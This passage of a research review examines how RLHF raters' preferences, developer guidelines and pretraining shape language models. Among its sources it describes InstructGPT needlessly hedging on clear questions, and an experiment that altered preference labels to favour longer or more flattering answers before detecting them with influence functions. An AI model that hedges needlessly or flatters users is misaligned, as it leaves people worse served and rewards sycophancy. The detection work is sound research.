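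The result is weaker evidence about preferences that paid raters share. The five groups had all passed the same screening, which favoured people who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. The second group had not been through that screening, but it came from the same suppliers. If people who do this work prefer longer answers than the public does, all of these groups would probably share that preference, and neither test would detect it.

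The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more writing prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Almost anyone would prefer the story, whatever their other preferences. The reward-model test is more demanding, but it doesn't show how the reward model would have changed without the busiest raters, because it removed a fifth of the raters at a time rather than the busiest ones specifically.

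### Raters from different pools

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two raters of each kind judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses from six AI models. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and crowdworkers picked opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs.

Some of these reversals may come from differences between individuals rather than between experts and crowdworkers. Two other experts might also have reversed the first two experts' verdict on some pairs, but with only two experts per pair, the data can't show how often. The share of reversals also depends on how the researcher treats split votes. It ranged from 2.5% to 29.8% when Jha used all 10,461 pairs and tried several rules for breaking ties.

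The experts and crowdworkers nevertheless ranked the six models in the same order, because most of their disagreements cancelled out when averaged. Jha estimates that with ten models of similarly varied quality, there would be an 86% chance that the two groups ranked at least one differently. Matching rankings also do not show that reward models trained on each group's answers would match, because a reward model learns from individual comparisons. Jha suspects that reward models would reproduce the groups' differences but did not train any.

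### The same model trained on different groups

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on different people's judgements. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five AI responses to gender-related prompts, scoring qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness separately, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

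The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models with direct preference optimisation, using ratings from one group at a time. When comparing two groups, they used the same number of ratings from each, so that dataset size would not affect the result. GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' responses; in an earlier check, it had agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional-awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. All three differences, described in the paper's summary as roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, were statistically significant, and the effects were consistent across the seven models.

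In each case, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the original responses as more toxic than men had, while liberals and white participants had rated them as less emotionally aware. These results show that differences between groups of raters can carry over into the trained model, even when the groups see similar material and the training method stays the same.

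The experiment does not test concentration, because everyone rated five responses, but it gives some idea of how much concentration might matter. If women supplied 80% of the ratings instead of 50%, and the effect grew in proportion to their share, toxicity would fall by about 0.01. The effect could be larger if training amplified the majority's view, or if the busiest women differed from other women.

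How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while taking a majority vote reduced it by 0.158. Part of the gap could come from keeping every rating, which left more ratings to train on. But averaging the ratings, which left one label per response as majority voting did, reduced toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting therefore seems to have discarded useful information about how strongly people disagreed.

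### Giving each rater equal weight

No published experiment appears to have capped or removed only the most active raters and then compared the trained models. The closest experiment is in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* by Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), who turned the scores in the PRISM dataset into 57,750 comparisons by 1,394 people.

The researchers borrowed a method for choosing citizens' assemblies, in which a lottery selects a panel that matches the population on characteristics such as age, education and religion. In one version, they drew a panel of 145 people and gave each member equal weight. In another, they kept everyone and weighted each person by their chance of being selected. There they also divided each person's weight among their comparisons, so people gained no influence by making more of them.

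The researchers trained models from Meta's Llama family and asked GPT-5.2 to rank the models' answers to 3,000 questions. The questions and the ranking were based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write for an earlier project. The table gives the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how many of the four rival versions each version beat on average. Every trained version received the same number of updates, so those with fewer comparisons made more passes through their data.

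| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel, with equal weight per person | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, weighted by chance of selection | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, with equal weight per comparison | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| None | – | – | – | 1.49 |

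The fairest test of reweighting compares the two models trained on everyone's data. The reweighted model won 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. This small improvement could come from changing the influence of active raters or the balance of demographic groups, because the researchers changed both. PRISM's participants also contributed fairly similar numbers of conversations, so there was little concentration to correct. Reweighting could have a larger effect on a dataset in which 20 people made most of the comparisons.

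The panel's 61.8% win rate against the ordinary model is higher than the weighted version's but harder to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that their weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could have drawn, so if better representation explained the panel's success, the weighted version should have done nearly as well. The researchers drew only one panel, which may have been unusually good by luck.

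The two versions with the least data also beat the two with the most, possibly because they went through their data many more times. The researchers retrained the two low-data versions with fewer updates, so that their parameters changed by about as much as those of the high-data versions. The ranking stayed the same, but the low-data versions still went through their data roughly 7 and 12 times.

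Other projects limit each contributor's influence by design but have not tested the effect of removing those limits. *Tournesol* (2021) describes a volunteer project that scores online videos under the rule "one voter, one unit force". The algorithm limits how much each person can shift the shared scores, so the most prolific contributors cannot dominate just by rating more videos. The paper does not compare an AI model trained on those scores with one trained on unrestricted data.

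*Whose Preferences?* (2024) describes an attempt to control each rater's influence in a dataset of fairness judgements about pairs of sentences. Raters had contributed unequal numbers of labels to an earlier dataset, so the researchers collected new labels. But they had to combine the new labels with the old ones to train models that performed well, and could then control each rater's influence only for the most controversial pairs. Equalising contributions can thus leave too little data to train a good model.

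### Tracing the effect of one comparison

Retraining a model without each rater in turn would show who had influenced it, but it would be expensive. Influence functions offer an estimate without retraining. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, use them to estimate how a reward model's error on a chosen test set would change if one training comparison had slightly more weight:

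influence = −(gradient of test error)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the comparison's loss).

A gradient measures how a quantity changes with each of the model's parameters, and ᵀ means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. H describes how sharply the training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move if the comparison had more weight. A positive result means more weight on the comparison would increase the test error. H is far too large to compute directly for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes.

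To test the method, the researchers took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and changed 6.56% of the choices to favour the longer response. In a second test, they changed 4.17% to favour the more flattering one. Influence scores identified the altered comparisons better than GPT-4o or several methods for finding unusual data. The researchers then applied the method to the original data and asked people to review 100 comparisons it flagged. The reviewers judged 47 of the original choices to be wrong.

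Whether a comparison counts as harmful depends on the test set. For the length experiment, the researchers chose a test set in which the preferred responses were both short and helpful. Comparisons from a rater who sincerely liked detailed answers would therefore look harmful. If a developer used the scores to discard data, the people who chose the test set would gain influence over the model.

Min and colleagues score individual comparisons rather than raters. They simulate an expert and a less skilled rater to show how the scores could help the less skilled one improve. No published study appears to have used influence functions to measure real raters' total effects on a reward model. The obvious method would be to add up the scores for each rater's comparisons, but Anthropic's public data doesn't identify the raters.

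Adding up scores can also be badly misleading for a large group. In the invented dataset, 20 busy people supply 800 of the 1,000 comparisons, and the reward gap in favour of style A is 0.58. Removing one busy person would shrink the gap by about 0.011, and the influence method, applied to the gap itself, estimates 0.010. Removing all 20 would lower the gap by 0.98, to −0.41, but the summed estimates predict a fall of only 0.21. The estimate is so far off because the method is designed for small changes to the data, and removing all 20 people would take out 80% of the comparisons. Only retraining would reliably measure the combined effect of a dominant group.

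### Matching models with survey respondents

Another approach is to ask a model survey questions and see whose answers it matches. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers with those of different groups of people. In the most striking result, answers from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of more than 99%.

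That near-unanimity could have arisen because reinforcement learning can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time. But it doesn't show that the raters admired Biden, or even that they judged any responses about him. Santurkar and colleagues say the model's opinions could come from the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who gave feedback or the model's designers. A match between the model's opinions and those of a group of survey respondents cannot show which of these was responsible.

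Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, adapted the method to reward models, which are closer to the raters' choices. For each survey question, Elle calculated the reward for every possible answer and converted the rewards into percentages, giving higher-scoring answers larger shares. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 American demographic groups, and did the same with PRISM's participants.

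How closely the results matched people's answers depended more on the reward model than on the group. Against everyone in PRISM, the best of the seven models scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the American groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models. The models most closely matched people in the South with less formal education, and matched people with strong political views less closely.

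This does not mean that less-educated Southerners did most of the rating, because the method is sensitive to how far apart a model's rewards are. A model that gives all the answers similar rewards will produce nearly equal percentages and so best match groups whose opinions are evenly divided. That could also explain why people with strong political views matched less well. To connect the results to raters, researchers would need to know who judged the responses in each model's training data and their views on the survey questions.

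Jha found that three open models, acting as judges, agreed with the majority of crowdworkers 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the majority of experts. Jha suggests that the models' developers may have trained them on crowdworkers' preferences, but has no record of the training data to check this.

### Do raters explain "delve"?

Language models use some words, such as "delve" and "intricate", far more often than people do. A popular explanation is that raters like these words. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with a small Llama model for which Meta had released versions from before and after training on human feedback.

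Both versions continued 9,853 scientific abstracts from 2020. The later version used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier one, and 813 of these were also more common in its text than in the human originals. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. Feedback is a plausible cause, but Meta had also trained the later version to follow instructions, use tools and avoid unsafe responses.

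The researchers then recruited 400 people through Prolific to choose between pairs of AI-written abstracts, with one abstract in each pair containing many of the overused words and the other few. Technology companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so the researchers recruited about 90% of the participants from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. After excluding people who failed attention checks, answered too few questions or went too fast, they had 4,039 choices from 213 people. These participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

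The paper reports this as highly significant, but the main test treats the 4,039 choices as independent, although each person made about 19 of them. A second analysis allows for differences between people, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. The figures reported for that analysis give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 56%, which is compatible with no preference.

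The experiment also provides little evidence about "delve" itself, because the researchers removed abstracts that contained the 21 most notorious words. It does not explain the rise of "nuanced" either, because participants chose the abstract with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when that abstract contained "nuanced". They may have recognised "nuanced" as a sign of AI writing, but the researchers had not planned to test that word.

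A preference of 52.4% could still matter if it is real. Under the idealised training formula, it would multiply the odds of the preferred style by about 2.6 with a β of 0.1, and by almost 15,000 with a β of 0.01. So the size of the preference alone isn't enough to determine how much of the overuse it explains.

Even if raters clearly preferred these words, it would still be unclear why. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters may be younger than the people who complain about the words, may speak a variety of English in which they are more common, or may use them as a quick sign of quality in an unfamiliar text. The experiment had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so it can't test whether region or dialect is responsible. Many of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared, which fits the age explanation.

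### Pretraining, guidelines and developers' choices

A model can favour some views before any rater judges its responses, because it first learns to predict enormous amounts of text in which some views and styles are much more common than others. Human feedback then makes some of those views and styles more likely to appear in its responses. To learn whether feedback led a finished assistant to favour a particular view, researchers need to compare it with the model from before feedback, as Juzek and Ward did with words. Otherwise, they may attribute to raters something the model learned from the internet.

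Guidelines are harder to separate from raters' own preferences, because both affect the same choices. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts. Someone who saw only the comparisons might conclude that the raters liked cautious answers, when they may have been following instructions.

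A developer can also change a model's behaviour by changing what it asks raters to prioritize. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when they produced the training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The same raters could therefore have chosen different responses at the two stages even if their own preferences stayed the same.

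Stricter guidelines can make data more consistent while giving more influence to the people who write them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* suggests that people who build datasets for accurate models should use guidelines to increase agreement between raters. That is sensible advice for questions with factual answers, but on questions of taste it could remove differences that the developer ought to know about.

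Developers also influence the results by selecting and training the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* treats InstructGPT's raters as an extension of the researchers' own judgement, because OpenAI selected them partly for agreeing with its staff. In an earlier project, Ziegler and colleagues gave raters about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. If the raters who do the most comparisons on such projects share a preference, it may have come from the people who selected and trained them.

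The choice of prompts also affects whose preferences reach the model. About 80% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model came from OpenAI's customers, so its raters had less control over the topics than Anthropic's did. Those customers were not typical of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which favoured people in the employees' networks.

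An experiment could separate the influence of raters' preferences from that of the developer's guidelines by having two groups of raters judge the same prompts and responses under each of two sets of instructions. Researchers would then train a copy of the same starting model on each of the four resulting datasets. Whether the models differed more by instructions or by group would show whether the guidelines or the raters had the stronger influence. To study concentration, one group could consist of a panel's busiest members and the other of its occasional members, with equal numbers of comparisons from each.
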